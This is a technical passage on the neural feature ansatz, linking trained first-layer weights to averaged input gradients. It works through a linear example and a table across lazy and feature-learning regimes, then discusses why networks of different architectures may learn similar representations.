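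The neural feature ansatz is a proposed law about a single network, so it requires no alignment between networks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that after training, the first-layer weights $W_1$ approximately satisfy

$$W_1^\top W_1\;\propto\;\mathbb E_x\bigl[\nabla_x f(x)\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top\bigr].$$

The left-hand side describes which input directions the first layer amplifies, and the right-hand side describes which input directions the output responds to, averaged over the data. According to Simon and colleagues, the relation is heuristic and inexact but often predicts the most strongly amplified directions very well. It has only partial theoretical explanations so far.

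If the ansatz held exactly, it would let us infer features from behaviour. Two fully connected networks that compute the same function have the same right-hand side, so their first layers would have to amplify the same directions. The linear example shows when this works. The trained network responds only to $x_1$, whatever the output multiplier $c$, so the right-hand side puts all its weight on that direction. The left-hand side depends on $c$:

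| Multiplier $c$ | Amplification of $x_1$ relative to $x_2$ | Cosine between the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.05 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 1.005 | 0.71 |
| untrained first layer | 1 | 0.71 |

The ansatz nearly holds when feature learning is strong. In the lazy limit it does no better than with untrained weights, because its left-hand side does not change during training. The fixed-kernel theorems therefore cannot explain why the ansatz holds, and they even imply that it should fail in a lazy network. The ansatz also needs adjusting for other architectures. In the two-pixel convolutional network, the filter is a single number and cannot weight one pixel more than the other, so one would have to compare it with gradients averaged over positions, which no longer show which pixel matters.

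In the feature-learning limit, the theorems explain why two wide networks with the same architecture, data and training procedure end up with the same feature kernels. But the equations for those kernels depend on both the architecture and the data, and no width theorem implies that different equations have similar solutions. Large width also makes the kernels of random features converge, through the law of large numbers, but this happens without training. Other proofs show that learned representations converge for reasons other than width. In deep linear networks, the convergence follows from a bias of stochastic gradient descent. For some other training objectives, it follows from assumptions about the process that generated the data.

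Simon and colleagues point to recent evidence that the similarity between trained networks of different architectures ultimately comes from structure in the data. A direct test would be to train the same architecture on data with different statistics. The similarity should survive this change if shared limits caused it. If the data caused it, a convolutional network trained on photographs may have more in common with a transformer trained on photographs than with a convolutional network trained on other data.
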